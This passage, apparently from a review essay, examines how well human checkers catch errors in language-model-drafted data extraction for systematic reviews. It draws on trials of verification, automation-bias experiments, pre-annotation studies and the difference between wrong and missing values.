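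Some of the rare-target effect may be sensible too. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, 20 of every 1,000 displays contained a tool. If people had kept the threshold they used when tools were common, they would have made about nine mistakes per 1,000 displays, two of them misses and seven false alarms. With the threshold they actually used, they made about seven, nearly all of them misses. They missed more tools but made fewer mistakes overall, which is sensible if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. In data extraction a miss is usually worse, because a false alarm usually leads only to a second look at the article.

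A wrong value in the finished form doesn't prove that the checker was biased. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence contradicting the machine was available to her. If the correct figure was in a supplement that nobody gave her, she made an error without bias. They would also excuse someone with an impossible workload. When the evidence was available, they call the bias weak if she didn't consult it and strong if she knew of it and followed the machine anyway. Software that records whether she opened the article can help distinguish the two, though she may have looked at the right table without taking it in.

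Comparisons are more informative than single errors. If reviewers given a wrong value get an item wrong, and similar reviewers given a blank field get it right, the suggestion caused the error. Skitka and colleagues needed a group without the aid to make this comparison. Where a reviewer focuses her effort is also informative. Someone who accepts country names at a glance but looks up every treatment effect is rationing her time sensibly. If she skips checking both equally often, or accepts wrong values as readily as right ones, sensible rationing no longer explains her behavior.

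The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, avoiding or overriding a machine that performs better than people do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human judgement. In data extraction, an averse reviewer might redo every field after finding one silly error, and replace some correct values with wrong ones. Macnamara reports that aversion is weaker where the criteria are clear and objective, so it should affect the checking of sample sizes less than judgements about a trial's quality. The same person may well show both failures, trusting the software too much at first and too little after an embarrassing mistake.

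### What to expect as machines make fewer errors

The proposed causes would have different effects on the catch rate, which is the share of machine errors that checkers notice. People anchor even on numbers from a wheel of fortune, so anchoring does not depend on the machine's record of accuracy. If anchoring is the cause, the catch rate should stay about the same as the machine improves. If the cause is fading attention or the rarity of errors, the catch rate should fall, because checkers will see longer runs of correct values and fewer wrong ones. Trust based on reputation could lower the catch rate even before the software improves, for example when a vendor announces a new model.

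If reviewers are trying to save effort, they should also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, because each one takes more work to find. Suppose a reviewer spends a minute on each field and catches 60% of the errors in the fields she checks. She finds one about every 33 minutes if 5% of fields contain errors, but only one every 167 minutes if 1% do. If she stops checking to save effort, she is likely to resume when checking becomes quicker or the field matters more. Quicker checking alone will help less if she stops because errors are rare, since she will still expect each value to be right.

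A falling catch rate does not always leave more errors in the review. If a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 fields and checkers catch 60% of them, 20 remain. If a new machine makes 10 errors, at most 10 remain, even if nobody checks. Smaller improvements are riskier. If the new machine makes 40 errors and checkers catch 40% of them, 24 remain, four more than with the old machine.

The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise, because a better language model will probably stop making absurd mistakes before it stops making plausible ones. Checkers would then become worse at telling right values from wrong ones as well. The search experiments did not test this, since they changed how often a tool appeared but not how much it looked like a tool.

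## Trials of verification in data extraction

A few trials have measured how well reviewers check each other's data extraction forms. Unlike the student pilots and the searchers, the participants did real data extraction. But they checked a colleague's answers rather than a machine's, and probably met far more errors than a good machine would make. In newer trials, a language model writes the first draft. Nearly all of these newer trials count only the errors left at the end, so a low count can come from either a good checker or a good draft.

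### Checking a colleague's extraction

Cochrane's handbook cites a 2006 study in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, in which Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues compared extraction by one person and verification by another with independent extraction by two people. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the error rates as 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent extraction. Independent extraction took about 50% longer. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) points out that this was limited evidence, because only four people did the extraction, all on one review topic.

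*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (Li, Saldanha and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods of data extraction. Twenty-six pairs, each with a more and a less experienced member, extracted data from six articles, using each method for two of them. In regular verification, the less experienced person filled in the form and the other checked it, changing anything they thought was wrong. The second method was the same, except that the first person used software, the Data Abstraction Assistant, to link every answer to its place in the article. In the third, both people filled in the form separately and then resolved their differences. The researchers scored the finished forms against an answer key.

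| Method | Items wrong | Time per article, compared with independent extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Regular verification | 16% | about 66 minutes less |
| Verification with pinned passages | 17% | 46 minutes less |
| Independent dual extraction | 15% | – |

The 66 minutes is the sum of two reported differences. Li, Saldanha and colleagues concluded that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items. The pins did not make the check more accurate, and they added about 20 minutes per article. Presumably people spent some of that time placing the pins, which a machine would do for them.

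These results allow a rough guess at the share of errors the verifiers caught. Saldanha and colleagues cite a study in which people extracting alone got about 30% of items wrong, counting any small discrepancy. If the first extractors in this trial had the same error rate, and the verifiers changed no correct answers to wrong ones, the verifiers must have caught about 47% of the errors to bring the rate down to 16%. The verifiers also had reasons to be suspicious that a reviewer with a pre-filled form may not have, because they were checking someone less experienced than themselves and perhaps one item in three was wrong.

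Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when two people compare independent answers. They recruited 100 postgraduate students at three centres in China, most of whom extracted data from ten trials of a drug and ten of a surgical treatment. The students needed only four numbers from each trial: the number of patients and the number of adverse events in each of two groups. Forty-three pairs then compared their answers and discussed the differences until they agreed. The students got 35% of the numbers wrong before this step and 22% wrong after it.

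That is a smaller improvement than independent mistakes would give. If two people each get 35% of the numbers wrong independently, both are wrong on about 12%, and a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would have at most that many errors left. The students had nearly twice as many. Either the same badly reported trials misled both members of a pair, or pairs often chose the wrong answer when they differed, and probably both happened. The handbook's view that a short discussion usually finds the mistake looks optimistic for students reading in a second language.

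Mismatches, such as a number attached to the wrong group of patients, did not become less common. About 10% of the trials contained one before the comparison and about 13% did afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Purely numerical errors fell from 52% of trials to 30%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on whether a number was correct and ignored which group it belonged to. A checker makes much the same mistake by finding 1.2 in the article and approving it as a standard deviation without checking that it is one.

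The 2023 version of the paper concludes that double extraction "can effectively reduce" errors. A 2024 version is titled *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, although it reports the same error rates, which are consistent with both descriptions.

In a talk for Cochrane, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner (2025) summarises this literature as finding errors in 16% to 24% of items after verification and 14% to 16% after dual extraction. The 24% seems to come from the Chinese students, who had in fact extracted independently. Without them, the error rate after verification is only one to three percentage points higher than after dual extraction, less than the arithmetic at the start might suggest. A second independent reading loses much of its advantage when people make many errors and often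 make the same ones.

### A machine writes the first draft

The largest test of a person checking a machine's draft is in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025). The study ran within six ongoing systematic reviews, on subjects from bereavement care to hospital infections. In one team, an investigator extracted the data and another checked them for accuracy and completeness. In the other, the model Claude extracted the data and a person made the same check. Adjudicators who did not know which team had produced which answers compared the two sets and, where they differed, used the articles to decide who was wrong. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

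| After verification | Claude's draft | Human draft |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. Missed items were the most common kind of error in both teams. The last two rows come from Gartlehner's talk.

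The result is encouraging for review teams choosing between these two procedures. With Claude in place of the first extractor, the final data were about as accurate, perhaps slightly more so, and the work took a median of 41 minutes less per study. But the trial did not measure how much the verifier contributed, because both teams had one and the comparison included no unchecked machine drafts. About 840 wrong items remained in the forms after someone had checked Claude's work. Around 75 of them were fabricated data, which should be detectable by comparing the form with the article.

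The difference between the two teams is also less certain than it looks. Gartlehner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy with Claude of 90.4% to 91.6%, the interval obtained by treating all 9,341 items as independent. They weren't independent, because a single review supplied 35% of them from just seven studies. In Gartlehner's 2024 version of the talk, which had results from the first two reviews only, error rates differed about six times as much between reviews as between methods. With Claude's draft, 5.5% of items were wrong in one review and 13.6% in the other, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for the human-only team.

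The time saved also varied. In the review of nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery, the team with Claude took a median of 85 minutes per study, compared with 60 for the human-only team. Time savings are also ambiguous evidence about checking, because a careless check is faster. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds per study, while the whole process, including human review, took just under 14 minutes. The reviewer's work took up almost all the remaining time, and she could have saved most of it by not reading the article.

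Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded. A current model would probably make fewer errors in its draft. This trial cannot show whether the verifier would then catch the same share of them, a question raised by the experiments on attention and rare targets.

### The error rate before the check

The abstract and the two talks give the error rate after verification but not the error rate of Claude's draft. The table below lists several possible error rates for the draft and, for each, the catch rate that would leave 9.0% of items wrong.

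| Errors in the draft | Catch rate if the verifier spoiled nothing | Catch rate if she spoiled 1% of correct items |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 10% |
| 14% | 36% | 42% |
| 20% | 55% | 59% |
| 31% | 71% | 73% |

The models in Clark and colleagues' review had a median error rate of 14% and a maximum of 31%, so the published result is compatible with either poor or fairly good checking.

An earlier test of Claude 2, with no human checker, widens the range further. In *Data extraction for evidence synthesis using a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2024) gave it ten published drug trials and asked for 16 items from each. It got six of the 160 items wrong (3.7%). This task was very likely easier than the one in the six reviews, since Gartlehner describes the articles as well written and well reported. If the drafts in the six reviews had been equally accurate, the verifiers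 would have more than doubled the number of errors. When the researchers ran the same prompts four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but all but one of the errors fell on different variables. If that is typical, a checker can't learn which fields to distrust from one round of mistakes.

The adjudicators' method adds a smaller uncertainty. They looked up the article when the two teams' answers differed, which happened for 22.8% of items. The teams' error rates add up to 20.0%, so all the recorded errors could be among those disagreements. In some disagreements neither team was wrong, for example when one recorded results for every patient assigned to a treatment and the other only for patients who followed it. If both teams made the same mistake, the adjudicators probably counted the item as correct. Such mistakes would not change the two-point difference between the teams, but more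 than 9.0% of items would be wrong and the catch rate would be lower than the table's figure.

It is unclear how common shared mistakes are. In *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, a human reviewer and Elicit, a commercial research tool, extracted the same items. The person was right on 86.7% and Elicit on 81.4%, but whenever they gave the same answer, it was correct. That supports treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, at least when neither has seen the other's answer. The Chinese students' results suggest the opposite, though they may reflect bad discussions more than shared mistakes.

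Review teams often don't keep the information they would need to measure how well their checking works. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research on security flaws, used a language model to draft its records, which the review team then checked against the papers. The team changed at least one of the 13 coded fields in 31 of 68 records but didn't log the changes field by field, so the number of changed values could be anywhere from 31 to 403 out of 884. Saving a copy of each record before checking it would have let the team count the changes exactly. To count the errors the check missed, someone would still have had to establish the right answers independently.

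### Newer trials

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial at Japan's national reference centre for emerging infections. Four doctors and a pharmacist, all experienced in evidence reviews, completed 20 tasks on six papers about mpox. For nine tasks they started from a summary by OpenAI's o3, a model since superseded, and for eleven they worked from the article without AI. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, so despite the random assignment there were no errors to compare.

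Ishikane and colleagues do not report how many errors o3's summaries contained, so the reviewers may have corrected every mistake or had none to find. Mistakes are plausible, because o3 received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably about half of an average one, and could easily have missed results reported later. The scoring was also lenient. The first author alone judged whether each summary conveyed the article's meaning, without knowing how the reviewer had produced it, and gave one verdict per task. Nine passes out of nine are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in three. The time saving was also uncertain, at 7.9 minutes per article (95% confidence interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster).

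Other recent work mostly compares machines with people. Elicit says that in a randomised trial its software had a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching experienced reviewers. This is evidence about the quality of the draft, and it suggests that people checking the draft may now rarely encounter such errors. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, a conference overview based on searches in May 2026, concludes that human oversight "remains essential" because performance varies and errors persist. Persistent errors are a good reason to have people check the output, but they don't show that checkers find the errors.

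The planned experiment on 100 paediatric trials could do better, because the researchers intend to use Claude Sonnet 4.6's output from before human verification. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes a test of whether the model can find its own errors, in which the researchers will compare the unverified output with the items on which the two teams still disagree after verification. Those items would be the wrong selection for measuring the human check, because when a verifier corrects one of Claude's mistakes, her answer will usually match the human team's and the item will drop out of the comparison.

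Suppose Claude gets 200 of the 4,400 independent items wrong and the verifier corrects 120 of them. The teams will then agree on most of those 120, so the disputed items will include most of the 80 errors she missed and few of the ones she caught. Judged by the disputed items alone, she will seem to have caught almost nothing, although she caught 60% of the errors. To measure her catch rate, the researchers would have to compare Claude's original answers with the verified ones on every item, and establish the right answer for at least a random sample of the items where the teams agreed. They would also have to ignore edits that only remove phrases revealing to the adjudicator that a machine wrote the answer, since the plan asks the verifier to make them.

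### Assigning the AI different roles

Macnamara proposes an experiment that directly targets automation bias by randomly assigning skilled researchers to four groups. One group would use a language model as an assistant, another as an independent second coder, and a third as a judge, while the fourth would work without AI. The researchers would either extract data for a new review or repeat the extraction for an existing one. Those using AI would record their time, prompts, the model's output, the steps of their own search, and the source of each data point.

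She hypothesizes that researchers' deference to the AI depends on its role. An assistant is junior to the person it helps, so an expert should feel free to overrule it. A second coder or a judge has more authority, so researchers might search less carefully or drop their own answers when the AI disagrees. If so, the groups with AI should make more errors than the group without it, perhaps especially in those two roles.

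This conflicts with the argument for using a machine as a second extractor, which is that the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the machine's. Both effects could be real. To find out which matters more, the experiment would have to make the second-coder group record their answers before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, a researcher in that group could read the AI's output first and use it as an assistant.

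The number of errors in the final data would be a poor measure of bias because it also depends on the model's accuracy. The logs Macnamara asks for would help because they would show what the model answered before the researcher decided. Data from the group without AI could not simply serve as the reference standard, because people make many mistakes on their own. Macnamara suggests comparing that group's data with the original review or having other researchers look for errors in it.

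In her design, researchers who write their own prompts will get different answers from the model, so one may have to find thirty errors and another five. With few researchers in each group, a difference in catch rates could come from differences in their drafts. The assistant group, at least, could all start from the same draft, with the same known errors.

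## Experiments with wrong values in pre-filled fields

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures. The task resembled checking a pre-filled form, except that each figure's source was on the same screen, so nobody had to search an article.

### The emissions-table experiment

The researchers first surveyed 3,187 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, asking six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, they invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated task, hoping the delay would keep the survey from influencing their work. Only 1,230 completed the task, so the researchers recruited others who had not taken the survey.

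Each worker read three screens of instructions and two worked examples, then checked ten tables from company reports, one per screen. Each table came with a statement giving a value attributed to the AI, such as 533 for the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020. (Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions.) The worker marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the values by hand, imitating four kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables.

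Everyone saw the same three tables first, then the other seven in random order. Only those seven, four of them with a wrong value, counted towards the results. The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a value either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

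Workers judged about two thirds of the values correctly. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of values that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. On BlackBerry's table, 79% of workers rejected the suggested value even though it was right. Seeing why it was right required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

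If the four wrong values were one of each kind, these figures imply an overall catch rate of about 67%. The false correction rate would be about 33%, or about 10% without BlackBerry. Nearly two thirds of all mistakes would come from two tables, BlackBerry's and the one that broke the definitions. Automation bias could explain why workers accepted the wrong value in the table that broke the definitions, but not why they rejected the right value in BlackBerry's. Many workers probably didn't understand the rules well enough. The experiment had no group that filled in empty boxes, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

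People spent about as long on screens with a wrong value (54 seconds on average) as on screens with a correct one (55 seconds).

### Correction effort, attitudes, first impressions and bonuses

Workers who had to type in a replacement accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues present the extra missed errors as one of two main findings in the journal version (*Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026). These workers were still slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%, *p* = 0.028), but that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, attitudes and time on the task.

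The researchers attributed the missed errors to the extra effort. Having to search for a replacement may also explain the drop in false corrections, because someone who doubts a correct value may find the same number in the table and change their mind.

Whether a review team should require checkers to correct the values they flag therefore depends partly on how often its machine is wrong. Suppose the requirement lowers both the catch rate and the false correction rate by five percentage points. In 1,000 fields with 50 errors, the checker misses 2.5 more errors but wrongly changes 47.5 fewer correct values. If someone else rechecks every flagged value against the article, though, false alarms take up time but don't reduce accuracy, so it is better to make flagging easy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group flags.

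Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The more sceptical half of the surveyed workers missed fewer errors and were more accurate than the more favourable half, though they also rejected more correct values. Workers who hadn't taken the survey, over half the sample, performed much like the more favourable half.

Being quick to doubt helped the sceptics here because most of the scored values were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, the same sceptics might do worse than the enthusiasts. Attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so another trait, such as general carefulness, may explain part of the difference. Still, Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers will overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems, and that worry seems to apply equally to reviewers who volunteer to try new software.

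Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how many later errors workers missed. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI or may have judged every value afresh. Three examples may also have been too few, especially for someone who didn't notice that they were wrong. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff report in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people correcting labels in an Alsatian dialect also adjusted their effort to how good the machine's labels seemed. So a checker's early experience with a tool may still matter.

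The bonus had no consistent effect either, but a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it. The workers may also have been trying their best already, and some wrote to the researchers to say the task interested them. Earlier studies of performance pay for online workers have had mixed results.

### People correcting machine-made labels

Researchers who build language datasets have used something like pre-filled forms for decades. They need texts in which every word or phrase has the right label, so they let a program label the text and ask people to correct it, a method called pre-annotation. It usually saves time, and in many studies the final labels are at least as good as hand-made ones. In an influential 1993 project, labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's labels and led to about 50% more errors.

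More recent results are mostly similar. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that correcting an accurate program's analysis of sentence structure was faster and gave more consistent results, with no loss of quality. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two people marking identifying details in pathology reports were also faster with machine suggestions, with little difference in quality. But Berzak and colleagues found that grammatical labels were worse when people edited a program's output.

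Some of the good results rest on weak measures. Beck and colleagues point to two studies by Lingren and colleagues (2012 and 2014) of clinical notes and clinical trial announcements. These studies judged quality by how well annotators agreed, but showing annotators the same suggestions can raise agreement without making the annotations more accurate.

*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) compared people's labels with a reference standard instead. Two people labelled the part of speech of every word in 50 English sentences by hand. Later they corrected machine-made labels for the same sentences, 25 labelled by a good program and 25 by a poor one. The table shows the percentage of words they labelled correctly.

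| Annotator | Program's accuracy | By hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Experienced | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less experienced | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less experienced | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less experienced annotator gained three percentage points from the good program, which was more accurate than that person working alone. The experienced annotator gained nothing from it, and with the poor program mislabelled about 12 more words out of 523. Fort and Sagot thought these extra mistakes so obvious that only a lapse of concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they concentrated more when working by hand, but also felt they could more easily overlook things that way. The experiment can't settle much, because it had only two annotators and they had seen the sentences before, but it illustrates how an average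 improvement can hide harm to the best checkers.

The program's accuracy also had little effect on the time saved. Correcting labels that were 81.6% right took about as long as correcting labels that were 96.4% right, probably because people spent most of the time reading. If the same holds for data extraction, a review team can't conclude that the machine made few errors just because checking was quick.

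One earlier experiment came closer to data extraction. As Fort and Sagot describe it, Alex and colleagues (2008) had people read papers on how proteins interact and enter the facts into a template. Perfect suggestions cut the time by more than a third and helped people find more of the facts. Imperfect suggestions cut the time by slightly less than a quarter.

### Why the surviving errors lean one way

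The experienced annotator in Fort and Sagot's experiment made scattered mistakes when labelling by hand. When correcting the good program's output, the same annotator labelled four past participles as adjectives, a mistake typical of that program. The less experienced annotator also made this mistake four times, but made it about as often by hand. If both annotators mislabelled the same four words, comparing their labels would not have revealed these mistakes.

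Such errors are systematic, not random, and part of the pattern comes from the machine. *EviStreams* includes an analysis of disagreements between three 2026 models and completed reviews, mostly from the fields where the models did worst. Of about 300 genuine model errors, 160 put a value in the wrong place, for example by taking it from another treatment group, time point or set of patients. One of the tool's example rules is to report the number of patients analysed, not the number enrolled. Without that rule, a model could easily report the number enrolled in trial after trial.

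Checking then makes the pattern stronger, because people catch some kinds of mistake more easily than others. If a machine made 100 errors of each of the four kinds in the emissions experiment, and checkers caught them at the rates found there, they would miss 18 spelling errors, 23 values from the wrong year, 23 from the wrong scope and 69 that break the definitions. Definition errors would rise from a quarter of the mistakes before checking to about half afterward. The exact share is uncertain because the 31% catch rate for definition errors probably comes from a single table.

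When Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues reran their prompts, they found that some machine errors did not recur in the same fields. Such errors may still be biased in one direction, for example if a model often extracts the result in the abstract, which tends to be the more favourable one.

The direction of the errors matters because a meta-analysis averages results, which partly cancels random errors but not errors in the same direction. For example, a meta-analysis might pool equally weighted blood-pressure trials, each with a standard error of 2 mmHg, and the form might contain an effect that is wrong by 4 mmHg for a quarter of them.

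| Trials pooled | Typical shift if errors go either way | Shift if all errors go the same way | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 mmHg | 1 mmHg | 0.9 mmHg |
| 80 | 0.22 mmHg | 1 mmHg | 0.4 mmHg |

More trials average out the random errors and shrink the margin of error, so the review looks more precise, but the systematic shift stays at 1 mmHg. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, warns that a wrong effect size can "silently corrupt" a meta-analysis. But the main measure it recommends for a tool's performance weights all errors equally, so it would give random and systematic errors the same score.

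A single random slip in a standard error can still do great damage if it gives one trial 100 times its proper weight. Some systematic errors mostly cancel out. For example, using the number of patients enrolled instead of the number analysed lowers the event rate in both treatment groups, but the ratio of the two rates barely changes if similar shares dropped out of each group.

People can adopt a machine's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people assess job applicants for 16 occupations using a simulated AI whose recommendations favored some racial groups. Without recommendations, their choices showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, they followed it around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

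A machine's proposed answer influences people more when the right answer is unclear. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the labels people gave to objects in pictures with and without a machine's proposal. It reports a clear bias towards the proposed label for kitchen objects, but little or none in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. If the same holds for data extraction, clearly reported trials would be affected least, and reviewers would tend to accept the machine's interpretation of badly reported ones.

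### From online workers to trained reviewers

Unlike the workers in the emissions experiment, reviewers know the subject and have a stake in the result. Their knowledge should make them better at noticing that a value breaks a definition, which is where the workers did worst. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the few studies that found the bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Schroeder and colleagues, whose online workers moved towards GPT-4's labels, also thought that domain experts might resist this influence more.

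Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, which was right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

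A radiologist has to interpret a mammogram, whereas a reviewer extracting data can usually find the number in print. On most fields, reviewers should therefore be better at resisting wrong suggestions than the radiologists were, though perhaps not on fields that need interpretation. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions in this experiment, and Fort and Sagot cite similar findings for trained annotators.

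Other differences make the reviewer's job harder. The online workers had ten values to check, each beside its source, and more than half were wrong. A reviewer may have 70 fields per article, dozens of articles and only a few errors, and may have to search a supplement for each check. Fatigue and the rarity of errors could lower her catch rate even if she is more competent and careful than the online workers. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the emissions experiment was too short to show fatigue.

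No published experiment seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to plant wrong values in professional reviewers' own pre-filled forms and count how many they catch. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports the nearest experiment, in which researchers put deliberate errors into a form that people had filled in and asked a language model to check it. They changed publication dates, gave every source the same objective, swapped columns and rows, and inserted four unrelated passages. The model caught two of about 60 wrong entries, and cited page numbers in support of some of the others. A newer model would probably do better. A person might too, because anyone who opened an article would almost certainly notice that its row in the form described a different study.

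## Wrong values and missing values

In the emissions experiment, every suggested figure appeared beside the table it supposedly came from, so the worker only had to compare the two. A machine that extracts data from a trial report can also leave something out, and then the person checking the form has nothing to compare with the report. By going through the form field by field, they can find wrong values, but they will find omissions only by luck.

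### A trial with two outcomes

Suppose a review needs two outcomes, target blood pressure and fainting, from a trial that assigned 100 patients to a blood-pressure drug and 50 to a placebo. A table in the article shows that 45 patients on the drug (45%) and 15 on the placebo (30%) reached their target blood pressure. A table near the end of a 40-page supplement shows that 12 patients on the drug and 2 on the placebo fainted.

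The machine enters the 45 and the 15 correctly, but it gives the size of the drug group as 150, the total for the whole trial. The success rate on the drug becomes 45 out of 150, or 30%, so the drug looks no better than the placebo. The form only has rows for outcomes the machine found, so it has no row for the fainting, which the machine missed.

The checker compares the form with the results table. The 45 matches, but she corrects the 150 to 100, the number in the heading of the drug column. The abstract mentions 150 patients, which could have misled her, but checking the right table is enough to find the error. She confirms the placebo numbers, reaches the end of the form and signs it off. Her catch rate is 100% if only wrong values count as errors, and 50% if missing outcomes count too. The review will include the drug's benefit in this trial but omit a threefold increase in fainting.

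A checker can confirm a value from one passage, but to confirm that a value is absent, she must read the whole report and its supplements. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an item missing from the form is in the report, and that it is equally likely to be on any page. If she has read half the pages without finding it, she should still put the chance at 11%, and after 90% of the pages, at about 2%. In general, a chance *p* becomes *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*) after she has read a share *s* of the pages without finding the item. The search will probably be harder in practice, because the items a machine misses tend to be in awkward places.

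### Two meanings of "omission"

People who evaluate language models use "omission" for an item that is in the source but not in the output. From here on, such an item is called a "missing item". In research on automation bias, an "omission error" is a person's failure to act because the machine gave no prompt, and the term keeps that meaning here. In the example, the fainting outcome is the missing item, and the checker's failure to look for it is the omission error.

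Missing items lead to omission errors because checkers also use a pre-filled form as a list of what to check, and items the machine missed aren't on it. Skitka's students seemed to use their aid the same way. They missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without an aid did.

If the form had a fixed row for fainting and the machine had filled it with "not reported", wrongly accepting that entry would be a commission error. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models fill in structured forms, similarly distinguishes a field that the output marks as empty from one that is missing from the output. The search takes as long in either case, but with a marked field the checker knows what to search for.

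### How far to believe "not reported"

A reviewer who always checks a treatment effect against the article may well accept "not reported" without checking, since it comes with no page reference to follow. How often "not reported" is wrong depends on the model and on how many of the articles report the item.

*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a small model that checked whether physics papers reported the settings needed to repeat their calculations. The model found about 70% of the reported settings, and almost everything it extracted was right. It missed far more settings than it invented, so its count of unreported settings was too high.

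If 80 of 100 papers report an item, a model that finds 70% of reported items and invents none will find 56 and mark the other 44 papers "not reported". Of those 44 answers, 24 are false. Reviewers who published the count of 44 would criticize that many papers for poor reporting when only 20 omitted the item. A model that finds 95% would mark 24 papers "not reported", 4 of them wrongly.

Even the better model's "not reported" answers are unreliable for items that nearly every paper reports. If 98 of the 100 papers give the number of patients, the model will answer "not reported" about seven times, and about five of those answers will be wrong. A checker who can't search for every missing value should start with the blanks where they would most expect the paper to give one.

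### How often models miss, misread and invent

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items in the source that the model extracts. Checking the entries in a form one by one can raise precision to 100%, but it does little to improve recall.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested three models on 58 trials from six meta-analyses. With a general prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted statistical results with 91% precision and 44.5% recall. A checker who corrected every wrong entry would still have left about half the results missing. Across all the models and prompts, 88% of errors were missing fields and 10% were wrong values.

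The proportions of wrong and missing values vary across other studies. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) also found that most errors were missing data when three models extracted outcomes from sepsis trials. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues, 2026), about half of a model's mistakes in screening, bias assessment and extraction involved missing information. Wrong answers were far more common than missing ones in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026).

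| Study | Models | Share of errors that were missing items | Share that were inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues (outcomes) | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73–93% | 4–10% |
| Li, Mathrani and Susnjak | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3, GPT-4o-mini | 88% | not separated from misreadings |
| Simmons and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 8% | 2% |
| Cox and colleagues | o3-mini | 51% | 9% |
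| Sulaimanov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Sonar Pro | 3–11% | not measured |

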